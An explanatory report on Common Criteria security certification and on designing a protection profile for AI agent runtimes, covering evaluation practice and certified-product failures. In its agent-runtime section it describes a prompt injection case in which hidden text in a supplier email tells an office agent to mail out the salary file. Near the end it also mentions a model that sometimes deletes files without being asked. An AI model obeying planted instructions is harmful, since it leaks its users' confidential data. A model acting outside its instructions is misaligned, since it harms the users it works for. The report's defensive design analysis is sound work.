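# A Common Criteria protection profile for AI agents: design, evidence and limits

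## How Common Criteria evaluates a product, and what an agent runtime is

Common Criteria (CC) is an international standard, published as ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of IT products. It was developed in the 1990s from separate American, Canadian and European criteria so that vendors would no longer need a separate evaluation in every country where they wanted to sell. An accredited laboratory examines a product against a written list of security claims, a national authority reviews the laboratory's work, and the product receives a certificate. Smart cards, routers, operating systems and office printers go through this process, often because government buyers ask for it.

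A protection profile (PP) is a reusable statement of threats and requirements for one type of product. Profiles exist for network devices, databases and drive encryption, among others. An AI agent is a newer type of product, a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by reading mail or changing files. An agent can cause harm because an outsider planted instructions in something it read, because its user made a mistake, or because the model behaved in a way nobody asked for. A PP for agents would have to set requirements that address each of these causes and that Common Criteria laboratories can check.

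### The course of an evaluation

When a vendor wants to sell a router to a ministry, the process starts with a protection profile (PP). *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), issued by the Common Criteria Maintenance Board (CCMB), defines a PP as an "implementation-independent statement of security needs" for a type of product. A router profile therefore sets out what any router must do and leaves the engineering to the vendor. The vendor usually does not write the profile alone, and working groups of vendors, laboratories, government agencies and academics draft most of the newer ones.

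The vendor then writes a security target (ST), a statement of its claims about this particular router. The ST identifies the product and specifies which part is under evaluation, called the target of evaluation (TOE). Everything else belongs to the operational environment, even if it ships in the same box. The ST sets the scope of all later work. Patel (2026), who has evaluated network and server products at an accredited American laboratory, writes in *SoK* that evaluators examine what is in the ST, "nothing more" and "nothing less".

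The vendor then hires and pays a laboratory to evaluate the router. The evaluators follow the vendor's manuals to set up the router in its evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings to which a certificate will apply. They run tests, look for vulnerabilities that an attacker of a given strength could exploit, and record evidence for each verdict. A companion standard, the Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM, or ISO/IEC 18045), divides this work into numbered work units. Much of the work is manual; Patel describes an evaluator building deliberately broken certificate chains and watching the network traffic to see whether the device rejects them for the right reason.

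The laboratory sends its evaluation technical report to the national scheme, the body that oversees evaluations in that country. The scheme's reviewers check whether the evidence supports the verdicts. If they are satisfied, the scheme issues the certificate and publishes the ST with a certification report. Buyers can therefore read the claims and a summary of the evaluation, but not the full technical report, which stays confidential. According to Patel, the whole process takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

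In the European Union, a common scheme called the EUCC has replaced the national schemes, according to atsec, a company that runs both laboratories and a certification body. The order of the work remains the same.

### From a threat to a test

The core of a profile or an ST is a chain of reasoning from what could go wrong to what the laboratory tests. In a hypothetical example, the router's administrators log in with a numeric code, and the router must lock after too many failed attempts.

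The chain begins with the security problem definition, which lists threats, organizational policies and assumptions. CCMB defines a threat as an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset. For the router, the asset is its configuration, the threat agent is an outsider who can reach the login page, and the adverse action is to guess codes until one works and then change the settings. CCMB's examples of threat agents include users who make honest errors, computer processes and accidents, and this breadth becomes important once the product contains a language model.

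A policy is a rule that an organization or a law imposes. The ministry might require that every access code have at least six digits. An assumption is a condition of the environment that evaluators take as true without testing, for example that the router stands in a locked room. Assumptions may cover only the environment, because the product's own behavior is under evaluation.

Security objectives then describe the intended solution in plain language and assign each part of it to the TOE or its environment. For example, "The router shall limit how fast anyone can guess an access code" is an objective for the TOE, while "The owner shall keep the router in a locked room" is an objective for the environment. The laboratory will not check whether the room is locked.

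A security functional requirement (SFR) is a standardized statement of what the product must do. It supplies details that the router's objective leaves open, such as how many guesses to allow. Authors normally build SFRs from a catalog in Part 2 of the standard. The entry for this case, FIA_AFL.1 ("authentication failure handling"), has blanks for the number of failures, the kind of login and the action to take. The author fills them in to require that after five consecutive failed administrator logins, the router refuses further attempts for fifteen minutes. FIA_AFL.1 depends on another entry, which requires users to authenticate. Such dependencies make it harder for an author to forget a requirement that the chosen one needs to be useful. The TOE security functionality (TSF) consists of the parts of the router that must work correctly for the router to meet its SFRs, such as the login code,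 the failure counter and the clock.

A security assurance requirement (SAR) specifies which documents the vendor must supply and which checks the evaluators must perform, such as testing the product themselves instead of relying on the vendor's results. These documents and checks are evidence that the router does what its SFRs require, but they do not themselves stop an attacker.

The test follows almost directly. The evaluator sets up the router from the manual, enters four wrong codes and then the right one, and expects to get in. After five wrong codes, the right one must fail, and fifteen minutes later it must work again. A careful evaluator repeats this on every interface that accepts the code, because a lock on the web page does little good if the remote command line has none. Patel points out that on an encrypted connection, a traffic capture can show that the device rejected a login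 but not why. To show that the lock caused the refusal, the evaluator also needs careful notes on the procedure and, ideally, an entry in the router's log.

The document must also contain a rationale for the links in the chain. Every threat needs at least one objective that addresses it, and every objective must trace back to some threat, policy or assumption. In an example from CCMB, threat T17 is that someone reads confidential information in transit between A and B, and objective OT12 is that the product keeps everything sent between A and B confidential. The rationale for T17 is only one line long because the objective directly counters the threat.

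Under the standard, countering a threat can mean reducing it sufficiently, so the router's lock does not have to make guessing impossible. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and without the lock, an attacker making ten guesses a second would find a random code in about fourteen hours on average. With the lock, five guesses every fifteen minutes come to 480 a day, which raises the average to almost three years. Whether three years is enough depends on how often the ministry changes its codes. Whoever writes the profile has to make that judgment, and the quality of the problem definition limits the value of everything that follows. CC takes that definition as given, with rules for how to write down a security problem but none for how to discover the right one.

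### Graded levels and exact conformance

Evaluations come in two styles. The older one uses evaluation assurance levels (EALs), seven preset packages of SARs. EAL1 rests mainly on functional testing, EAL4 adds examination of source code, and EAL7 requires a formally verified design. At a higher level, evaluators check the claims in the ST more deeply. A higher level adds no security functions, and a product with few claims can still reach one. A vendor can also write its own claims without using a protection profile. Combitech's *Current certifications*, a list from a Swedish certification body, includes a 2026 evaluation of an OpenText authentication product at EAL3 with an added requirement on fixing flaws, and gives the protection profile as "None".

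The other style is exact conformance. According to a profile document from AppSW-iTC (2022), an international working group on application software, the ST must include every mandatory SFR, may add optional and selection-based SFRs that the document offers, and may contain no others. The American scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership, has dropped EALs in favor of this model. These profiles usually come with prescribed test activities for each requirement, so that different laboratories check it in much the same way. The standard also defines two looser kinds of conformance. Under strict conformance, the ST contains everything in the profile and may add more, and under demonstrable conformance, it may solve the same security problem in an equivalent or more restrictive way.

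Exact conformance makes products comparable, which graded evaluations of self-written claims do not, but it leaves anything outside the profile unexamined. If a router profile left out password-guessing attacks, no vendor could claim a lockout feature under it, however good the feature. This is a serious drawback for a new type of product, whose threats are still being discovered. The PP-Module partly addresses it. A PP-Module is an add-on to a base profile that covers an optional function or use and can be revised separately.

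Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, an agreement among more than thirty countries, a developer can have a product certified in one member country and use the certificate in the others, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* explains. The arrangement's 2014 text says members must recognize evaluations against a collaborative protection profile, which is one developed by an approved international group. For other evaluations, they must recognize assurance only up to EAL2, together with requirements on flaw remediation. A certificate at EAL5 then counts abroad as EAL2 unless a further agreement applies, as one does within Europe. An agent profile meant for the world market would therefore need either modest assurance requirements or the backing of an international group.

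### The edition in force in late 2026

The standard is between editions. ISO (2026) published a new Part 5, which contains the EALs, in April 2026. ISO (2026) published a new Part 1 in May, replacing the 2022 edition, and the European version of the evaluation methodology, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 18045:2026* (2026), followed on May 26. Conference speakers call this revision "CC/CEM 2026". The program of ICCC, the field's annual conference, included a talk titled "The Day after CC/CEM 2026", and CCUF, the CC users' forum, scheduled a session on the changes for its September workshop.

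The 2026 edition is the current ISO standard, but evaluation projects have been slower to adopt it. The recognition arrangement issues its own free copy of the criteria, and the projects on Combitech's 2026 list name CC:2022 as their version. According to Common Criteria's *Publications*, anyone who works from CC:2022 must also apply its corrections, and CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) is 263 pages long. In March 2026, CCUF (2026) complained that these corrections made CC:2022 hard to use and urged ISO to publish the revision as soon as possible.

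The arrangement's timetable, CCMC's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023), covers only the previous change, from version 3.1 to CC:2022, which is nearly complete. According to atsec's one-page summary, *CC:2022 & CEM:2022 Transition Policy* (2023), new exact-conformance evaluations under version 3.1 end on December 31, 2026. Evaluations under CC:2022 may use profiles written for version 3.1 for one more year.

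The 2022 and 2026 texts differ little for someone writing a new profile, because threats, objectives, SFRs and SARs keep their roles. ISO lists the main changes to Part 1 as revised terminology, clearer rules for claiming conformance to packages of requirements, more accurate rules on what a PP-Module may build on, and corrections.

### What a certificate claims

According to Patel, a certificate means that an accredited laboratory examined a specific version of a product, in a specific configuration, against the requirements in its ST, using the CEM, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. For example, sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable database from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, lists a June 2026 certificate for Junos OS 24.2R2 on Juniper's EX4400 switches. That certificate is valid for two years, while a French certificate of the same date, for software on an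 identity chip, is valid for five.

In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Masaryk University researcher Mariia Bakhtina said that most people take "certified" to mean that a product meets all the necessary criteria for its kind. She explained that the product meets the criteria the vendor claimed, within the defined scope. A certificate does not guarantee that the product is free of vulnerabilities, and researchers have found serious ones in certified products. It also does not cover the next software version, other settings, or functions outside the TOE, which may include the ones customers use most.

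Suppose the router's vendor lets a central company directory check the access codes and declares the directory part of the environment. The lock against guessing then becomes an assumption instead of a requirement, so the ST remains valid but the laboratory has no lock to test. Patel thinks each such delegation may be reasonable but warns that enough of them leave little for an evaluation to test. CCMB states in the standard itself that when the TOE is only part of a product, nobody should present the result as an evaluation of the whole product.

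The certificate therefore has real but limited value. It means that someone independent has checked definite claims by a known method, but a buyer can tell whether those claims matter to them only by reading the ST.

### The agent runtime

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it cannot, for example, open a mailbox. The agent runtime is the software that feeds the model its inputs, carries out the actions specified in its output, and holds its permissions and memory.

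The running example is an office agent that reads a company's mail, edits shared files and sends messages on behalf of employees. An employee types, "Check whether the supplier has confirmed the delivery date, put the date in the project plan, and let the team know." The runtime first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see. The context contains standing instructions from the developer, the employee's request, a description of each available tool, and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. A tool is a function that the runtime can run, such as "search mail", "read file" or "send message".

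The model responds with a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. The first call is to search the mail for the supplier's name. If the runtime allows the request, it performs the search, adds the results to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. In later rounds, the model makes tool calls to open one of the messages, then to edit the plan, then to send a note to the team. The task ends when the model produces an ordinary reply instead of a tool call. The model affects the company's data only through the runtime.

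Permissions determine what the runtime can do. The office agent typically works with the employee's own access rights, so it can read whatever the employee can read and write to anyone the employee can write to. The runtime may narrow these rights, for example with a mediator, a deterministic component that allows or refuses each tool call by rules the model cannot change. Memory is whatever the runtime stores from one session to the next, such as a note that the finance director wants figures in euros. Memory makes the agent more useful, but a bad instruction saved there can affect its behavior weeks later.

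The weak point of this arrangement is the context, where the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's message all reach the model as one stretch of text. The runtime can label the parts, and developers train models to give some labels more weight than others, but nothing strictly separates text the model should obey from text it should only read. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in content the model will process, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user or the developer. Some writers also use the term for hostile input that users type themselves, but the important case for the office agent is the outsider, or external injector.

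Suppose the supplier's message ends with an instruction, in tiny white type, to find the current salary file and send it to a specified address before answering. The employee would not see the instruction, but the model receives it along with the delivery date. If the model complies, it issues two ordinary tool calls, one to read a file and one to send a message. The employee has the right to do both, so a check of access rights alone would let them pass. The attacker needs only the company's email address, not a password or a flaw in the mail program.

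The router's lock depends only on whether a counter has reached five, so an evaluator who has seen it work has good reason to expect it to work tomorrow. The office agent's handling of the supplier's message is harder to predict because it depends on a model whose response can change with the wording of the request, and sometimes from one run to the next.

The AppSW-iTC document that sets out exact conformance is a PP-Module "for Agent Applications", where "agents" means conventional programs that run on a company's machines and are managed by a central server, rather than AI agents. The module adds a single threat to its base profile, an attack on the communication between such a program and its partners. Two mandatory SFRs address this threat. They require an administrator to approve each connection between parts of the product, and the product to protect its data in transit with a standard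 protocol such as TLS. An office agent could meet both requirements, and the supplier's hidden lines would still reach the model over an encrypted connection.

The CC community's work on AI is at an earlier stage. None of the technical groups that CCUF listed in March 2026 dealt with AI, and CCUF mentioned it only as a possible area for a new group. CCUF also noted ISO projects on extending the standard to AI functions and on rating the difficulty of attacks against deep learning. The 2026 conference program had several sessions on evaluating AI products, including a talk from the French laboratory CLR Labs on an "Agnostic AI Protection Profile".

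## What has happened to certified products

To judge what a certificate for an agent runtime would be worth, we need to know how often certified products turn out to have serious flaws, and why.

### Volume, mix and cost

National schemes certified 382 products in 2024, according to *CC Statistics 2024*, a yearly count by the Spanish laboratory jtsec. That is well below the record of 470 in 2023 but close to the totals for 2021 and 2022. In 2026, the sec-certs database held 6,995 records of active and archived certificates. Smartcards and the chips inside them account for 32.8 percent of all certificates in the sec-certs statistics, network devices for 13.9 percent and multifunction office machines for 11.1 percent.

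The 2024 certificates show how much the schemes differ. About half, 186, were at EAL4 or higher, and most of those came from France, the Netherlands and Germany. Another 148, mostly from the United States and Canada, used a protection profile with no EAL. Only 48 were at EAL1 to EAL3. Any average over all certified products therefore combines chips that specialists attacked in a laboratory with printers that passed a fixed list of tests.

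In 2024, 85 percent of certified products claimed conformance to a protection profile. The profile for security chips was the most used, with 80 products, followed by the one for network devices, with 57. The profile for application software, probably the existing profile most similar to one for AI agents, had 17.

Figures on cost are rough. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) gives the same range as Patel for time and money, and adds that the cost can be higher. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost for most certified products in the hundreds of thousands of euros. Certification takes time even when there is only a document to evaluate and no product to test. JISEC (2026), the Japanese scheme, certified a profile for an identity-card program almost seven months after the Japanese government applied in August 2025. The industry is open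 about the problem. The program of the 2026 ICCC said that certification "is where good products go to slow down" in its advertisement for a workshop.

### Matching certificates to known flaws

For the *sec-certs* study, Janovsky and colleagues collected the official portal's records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, together with 10,712 documents. They looked for the certified products in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an American government catalog of publicly known flaws. Each flaw has an identifier, called a CVE number, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10 and a list of affected products.

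The catalog and the certificates often use different names for the same product, so the researchers wrote a program to pair them. It accepted a pair if the vendor was the same, the main version numbers matched and the product names were similar enough. For example, a certificate for version 5.1.2 could be paired with a catalog entry for version 5.1. Two of the researchers checked the program's results for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89 percent of the matches correct.

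The program found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (about 5 percent) and 274 of the archived ones (about 7 percent). Of the vulnerabilities, 59 percent became public after the product was certified, and 40 percent became public while the certificate was still valid.

The 59 percent figure is easy to overinterpret. Evaluators cannot look up a flaw that nobody has reported yet, and people keep finding flaws in any product that stays in use. The other 41 percent of flaws were public before the certificate was issued, so evaluators could have looked them up, but the vendor may already have patched them. The public documents rarely list the patches in a certified version. In at least one case, the vendor fixed three such flaws only three years after certification.

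Janovsky and colleagues call their counts a lower bound because some flaws get no CVE number and some catalog entries don't list every affected product. They also set the program to avoid false matches, which makes it miss some true ones. The program found a catalog entry for only 684 certificates (13 percent). For the rest, a count of zero means only that the program found no entry.

Two features of the method raise the count instead. Roughly one match in ten is wrong, and the program counts a flaw anywhere in the product, even outside the evaluated boundary. The researchers defend the second choice on the grounds that users generally expect a certificate to cover the whole product. Both effects are probably small compared with the missing 87 percent. Among the 684 certificates with a catalog entry, more than half had at least one known vulnerability, though a product may be in the catalog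 because someone reported a flaw in it. The true share for certified products in general could lie anywhere between these figures, and the study's data are not enough to narrow the range.

Smartcards are the largest category, yet the program found only two distinct vulnerabilities in them, affecting 23 certificates. Both had been widely publicized. The low count is weak evidence that the cards are secure, because the smartcard industry does not use the CVE system as its main channel for reporting flaws. The researchers therefore left smartcards out of the rest of their analysis.

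The study has no control group of similar products without certificates, so it cannot show whether certification reduces the number of flaws. It can only compare the kinds of mistakes involved. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, were the most common, followed by poor checking of input. An earlier study of open-source software had found much the same mix, so certified products evidently contain ordinary programming errors.

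### Assurance levels and severity

If deeper evaluation makes products safer, those at higher levels should have fewer or milder vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation (rho), which compares the order of products on two scales. It ranges from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orders). They counted only vulnerabilities that became public while the certificate was valid, and ran the test for the EAL and for individual assurance requirements, which have their own levels.

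| Level of | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Configuration management scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A product's EAL has almost no relation to how many known vulnerabilities it has. The correlation is −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 2,927 certificates. EAL correlates more clearly with average severity, and chance is unlikely to explain that result. The researchers call the severity correlations strong, but this overstates them. A correlation of −0.28 means that the ranking by EAL accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the ranking by severity. Average severity can also be calculated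 only for products with at least one known vulnerability, so this result rests on a few hundred products at most.

Deeper evaluation may have removed the worst flaws before certification. Vendors who pay for higher levels may also have been more careful to begin with, or the products at those levels may be simpler or draw less attention from attackers. A correlation is not enough to separate these explanations or to predict what would happen to a particular vendor's product at a higher level.

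The row for flaw remediation, the vendor's procedure for handling reported flaws, shows why the table needs careful interpretation. Products with higher levels of flaw remediation had slightly more known vulnerabilities, probably because vendors with a good procedure publish more of the flaws they find.

The correlations are also limited because they exclude smartcards. According to *Chain of trust*, 97 percent of smartcards hold EAL4 or higher, and they make up 72 percent of all active certificates at those levels. Most of the products that went through the deepest evaluations are therefore missing. For an agent profile, the correlations give little reason to pay for a high EAL for its own sake. They are compatible with spending more on testing and vulnerability assessment, but too weak to settle the choice.

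### ROCA and the chips beneath other products

The best-known failures are in the category that the statistics leave out. In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw, which they named ROCA, in a software library on Infineon's security chips. The library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA private key depends on two large secret prime numbers, and the library chose primes with a regular structure. For common key lengths, this made it practical to compute the private key from the public one without physical access to the chip.

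The chips had certificates at high assurance levels, where evaluation covers attackers with high attack potential. Attack potential is CC's score for the effort an attack requires. As Patel points out, the laboratories had therefore examined the chips with capable attackers in mind and still missed the flaw.

The flaw then spread through composite evaluation, the practice of certifying a product in layers. A laboratory evaluates the chip first, and a later evaluation of the card's software relies on that result. The card's vendor has to show that it uses the chip as the chip's certificate requires, but nobody examines the chip's cryptography again. This saves a great deal of repeated work, but a mistake in the bottom layer passes into everything above it. Janovsky and colleagues found in *Chain of trust* that 77 other certified products referred, directly or through intermediate products,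 to a single Infineon chip with the ROCA library. By late 2023, 23 percent of valid smartcards relied on the ten most referenced products, all of them chips.

Certificates did not make it easy to find out who was affected. In June 2017, an incident report from an Austrian provider went to all EU member states. It named two vulnerable products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's identity card used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could vote online with the card.

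Two groups of flaws disclosed in 2019, TPM-Fail and Minerva, had a different cause. The time a chip took to produce a digital signature depended slightly on secret numbers, so an attacker who timed many signatures could work out the key. TPM-Fail affected a certified chip of the kind that stores keys in laptops. Minerva affected a certified smartcard built on a certified cryptographic library. The library offered a "secure" and a "fast" set of functions, and its documentation made clear that the fast set lacked protection against some attacks of this type. The researchers who found the flaw think the card's developers used the fast set by mistake. If they are right, the product was insecure because of how one certified part used another.

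A newer case, EUCLEAK, became public in 2024. NinjaLab, a French security company, found that another Infineon library leaked information about signing keys through the chip's electromagnetic emissions. An attacker with physical access to a YubiKey 5, a common login token, could extract its key and make a copy. Roche's *EUCLEAK* quotes marketing material that presents the chip family as suitable for certification up to EAL6+. Kondziela's *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) describes work that the security company NCC Group began in late 2024 to reproduce the attack.

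According to NinjaLab, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 CC evaluations at the highest levels. That count probably overstates how often anyone examined the library containing the flaw. If many of these were composite evaluations that relied on earlier work on the same library, there were far fewer independent examinations. Agent products have a similar structure because many runtimes depend on a small number of models, so 80 certificates for products built on one model would not mean that the model had been independently tested 80 times.

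### The PIN terminal and the paperclip

Many critiques of Common Criteria cite a case from British card payments, usually without an important detail. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) describes attacks on two widely used PIN terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had tamper defenses, but the line that carried data between the customer's card and the terminal was poorly protected. On one terminal, the researchers needed only a small hole in the case and a paperclip to tap it. A criminal could use such a tap to record card details and PINs.

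The attack illustrates a system-level failure. Tamper sensors around some parts of a terminal do not help if the valuable data travels along a wire they do not cover. An evaluation that checks each defense separately can miss this gap.

It is less clear what the case proves about CC certificates, because sources disagree on whether the terminals had one. Drimer and colleagues call the terminals certified, and Patel lists one of them among the failures of certified products. According to Electronic Payments International, the card company Visa and the British payments association APACS said the terminals had been through a CC evaluation. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the British scheme, had not heard of the evaluation and said the terminals had never received a CC certificate. Visa and APACS refused to release the evaluation report.

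A laboratory may well have evaluated the terminals, but without certification no scheme reviewed its work and no public report described it. The case is therefore weak evidence about certified products, but stronger evidence that "evaluated under the Common Criteria" can be an empty phrase. A buyer of an AI agent should ask for the certificate and the security target, and treat such a phrase as advertising if it comes without them.

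### Windows in a friendly environment

In the early 2000s, Microsoft had a version of Windows certified at EAL4. According to Janovsky and colleagues' summary of an analysis by the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro, the evaluation assumed a non-hostile and well-managed community of users. That assumption does not hold for a home computer under attack from strangers on the internet, though it fits an office where colleagues occasionally open the wrong folder.

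This could happen without anyone making a mistake. The evaluation assumed friendly users, so evaluators could examine Windows to the full depth of EAL4 without asking how it would withstand a determined attacker. The assumptions determine which attackers the claims cover, and a buyer can't learn those assumptions from the level alone.

A more recent certification report, SERTIT-115 for a network camera, states that attackers "have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface, which an attacker would try first. Janovsky and colleagues also found vendors who responded to a newly discovered flaw by narrowing the scope of the certificate instead of repairing the product. This can be reasonable if the component cannot be updated, but a buyer may not notice that the certificate now covers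 less.

The equivalent for the office agent would be an assumption that everyone who sends mail to the company is trustworthy. Prompt injection would then fall outside the evaluation, and the certificate would still be valid. A protection profile can prevent this by listing hostile mail as a threat that the product must counter.

### Who pays the laboratory

Critics have long argued that evaluations suffer because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Vendors want certificates quickly and cheaply, so a laboratory known for finding problems may lose customers to a more lenient one. The buyers who would be harmed by a poor evaluation have no say in the choice, and they cannot compare laboratories because the full technical reports are confidential. Patel traces the argument to the security economists Anderson and Fuloria, who in 2009 described certification as a market in which one side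 knows much more than the other.

Janovsky and colleagues agree that laboratories have an incentive to pass products that should fail. They add that outsiders cannot repeat the evaluations, because laboratories keep their steps, tools and results secret, and that the same laboratory usually handles re-evaluations. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How Certification Systems Fail*, Steven Murdoch introduces an article he wrote with Mike Bond and Ross Anderson about the Ware report, a 1970 American study of computer security. The three argue that certifiers failed to follow the report's recommendations, and that this can explain why nobody caught flaws in certified banking systems sooner.

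The schemes answer that nobody has to trust the laboratory alone, because laboratories must be accredited under ISO 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, and an independent body reviews their results. In Japan, for example, that body is a government agency, and IPA's *IT Security Evaluation and Certification* describes the agency's role as giving "independent confirmation" that the results are valid. Exact conformance is another safeguard, because prescribed tests leave a laboratory less room to go easy on a customer.

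This answer is reasonable for the prescribed tests. It is weaker for the search for unknown vulnerabilities, which no list can fully prescribe and which depends on the evaluators' skill and remaining time. Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent and follows its procedures, but not whether its evaluators took extra time to investigate a suspicious detail.

The reviewer is sometimes a private company rather than a government office. In Sweden, atsec runs a private certification body accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organizations that certify products. SGS Brightsight, whose laboratories evaluated 81 of the 382 products in 2024, also has a certification body. The standard requires impartiality, but a private certifier also has a commercial interest in keeping its customers.

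Schemes differ in how strictly they apply their own rules. The German and Dutch schemes require a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in a composite product every 18 months. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues found that only 1 percent of Dutch smartcard evaluations relied on a certificate older than that, against 19 percent in France and 23 percent in Germany. Some of the apparent violations may reflect reassessments that the schemes never published. The French scheme has evidently improved, since the share fell to 4 percent among certificates issued since 2020.

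The evidence that vendor payment corrupts results comes from incentives and individual cases, not from measured differences between laboratories. Payment also explains some failures better than others. A vendor-friendly laboratory might well accept a camera evaluated on the assumption that its network is safe. But finding ROCA and EUCLEAK took original research, and a government-funded laboratory could easily have missed them too.

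### Defects that never reach a database

A count of vulnerabilities in certified products leaves out the defects that vendors fixed to get the certificate. Patel describes the kind of defect that evaluators find in testing. A security target lists twelve encryption options, but the device offers only nine, or a device that is supposed to reject outdated protocols accepts one. The vendor then has to change the product or withdraw the claim, and no public catalog records the defect.

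Patel gives no frequencies, and his experience comes from a single laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Still, evaluation would plausibly be good at this, because each claim is definite, the test is known in advance, and the result is visible on the network. An evaluator could test a mediator that must block certain tool calls in the same way, by attempting each forbidden call and seeing whether it goes through.

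Evaluation may also change how vendors work before testing begins. According to *Chain of trust*, some certified products go through stricter development and have safeguards that their uncertified counterparts lack. Janovsky and colleagues do not measure this effect, but it would fit the lower severity of flaws at higher assurance levels.

The published documents are useful even when an evaluation has missed something. Before EUCLEAK, NinjaLab attacked the chip in Google's Titan security key, using German and Dutch certification reports to find smartcards with similar chips that were easier to study. The researchers spent half a day to a day searching by hand for other affected products. With the sec-certs tool, Janovsky and colleagues did the search in 15 minutes and found 15 further certificates that referred to the vulnerable library. Uncertified products often have no public record of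 which library they contain.

A certificate also gives a government some leverage after a flaw appears. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by the BSI, the German cybersecurity agency, apparently had the flaw and had to be recertified because they met the security criteria only with updated software.

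## Deciding whether the model is inside the evaluated boundary

Anyone writing a profile for agent runtimes first has to decide how the language model relates to the evaluated boundary. This decision determines what evidence vendors must supply, what a laboratory can test and which kinds of harm the certificate covers.

Vendors that add AI to conventional products already face this question. The Swedish firewall maker Clavister (2025) announced on March 4 that its latest "AI-powered" software had been certified at EAL4+, and described its AI-based threat detection as a major advance in the release. Clavister (2025) later clarified that the AI functionality is not part of the security target (ST). *Certification Report Clavister cOS Core 15.00.00* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, confirms the claims that the ST does make, but a buyer who read only the announcement could easily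 have thought that a laboratory had examined the AI.

A firewall still works as a firewall without its anomaly detector, so the buyer loses little if the evaluation leaves the detector out, but an office agent does nothing without its model. According to atsec, the American scheme, NIAP, revised its Policy Letter 12 in February 2025 to require that a protection profile include the product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". A profile for agents that covered only logins and encrypted connections would probably fail this test. One that required controls on every action the agent takes would be more likely to pass, although NIAP has not ruled on such a profile.

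### Inside the product but outside its security functionality

A component can be inside the target of evaluation (TOE) without belonging to the TOE security functionality (TSF), the part that the security requirements depend on. The software that draws a router's start-up logo is an example. Evaluators check that such a component cannot interfere with the TSF, but they don't check how well it works.

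A model can therefore be part of the TSF, part of the target but outside the TSF, or part of the operational environment. The ST also has to state what it assumes about the model. If two vendors both place a rented model in the environment, but one treats its output as possibly hostile and the other assumes it behaves well, their certificates will mean very different things.

### The model as an untrusted component

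Seth Nielson, chief executive of the American company Crimson Vista, has proposed a way to certify products that contain language models under the existing rules. *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), the abstract of his ICCC talk, explains that CC evaluation presumes a given input produces a predictable output, which is not true of a language model. In the long term, Nielson would add packages of requirements to protection profiles to limit this variability. For vendors who need a certificate now, he proposes an EAL2 evaluation that treats the model as an isolated component outside the TSF and relies on deterministic mediators to enforce the security requirements.

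Under this approach, the vendor's evidence is about the mediator. At EAL2, it includes a description of the mediator's interfaces, an outline of its design, the vendor's test results and a security architecture description (ADV_ARC), which explains how the TSF protects itself from tampering and why nothing can bypass it. The evaluators repeat some of the tests, add their own and look for weaknesses that an attacker with basic attack potential could exploit (AVA_VAN). Patel describes this attacker as someone with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Such an attacker is weak by smartcard standards but can still send an email with hidden instructions.

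The vendor does not have to document the model's training data or weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). This helps the many runtime vendors that rent the model and could not obtain such evidence. Patel describes the same problem with random number generators. The source of randomness is often in a chip from another company that will not document it, and the product vendor cannot do so itself.

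The resulting claim would be that the runtime carries out only the tool calls its rules allow, whatever text the model produces. The laboratory would not have checked whether the model finds the right delivery date or ignores the hidden lines in the supplier's message.

Operating systems have long treated ordinary programs and users as untrusted. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user and the runtime to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to files and devices. Tools correspond to system calls, which programs use to request services from the kernel. Users can rely on the kernel to protect their files without proof that every program on the computer is well behaved.

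### The model as a protected asset

CLR Labs has developed a modular protection profile for machine-learning systems in general, which its AI testing director, Ilyes Azouani, was due to present at the same conference. According to ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), CLR Labs applies vulnerability analysis and conventional penetration testing to AI-specific assets, whereas most current work evaluates an AI system by trying to exploit the model itself. CLR Labs takes these assets from prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems.

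In CC, an asset is something of value that the product protects. The office agent's assets might include the model's weights, its standing instructions, the stored memory and any data the vendor uses for further training. If the profile places them inside the target, the vendor has to document where each is stored, who can change it and how updates arrive. The evaluators also need access to test how well the assets are protected. They might try to replace the weights with an altered copy, read another employee's memory or slip a false record into the training data.

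A successful evaluation would support the claim that the model and its data resisted theft and tampering by an attacker of a stated strength. This is useful because a mediator cannot detect a swapped model. But even if a laboratory confirms that nobody has altered the model's weights, the model can still cause harm, for example by sometimes deleting files without being asked.

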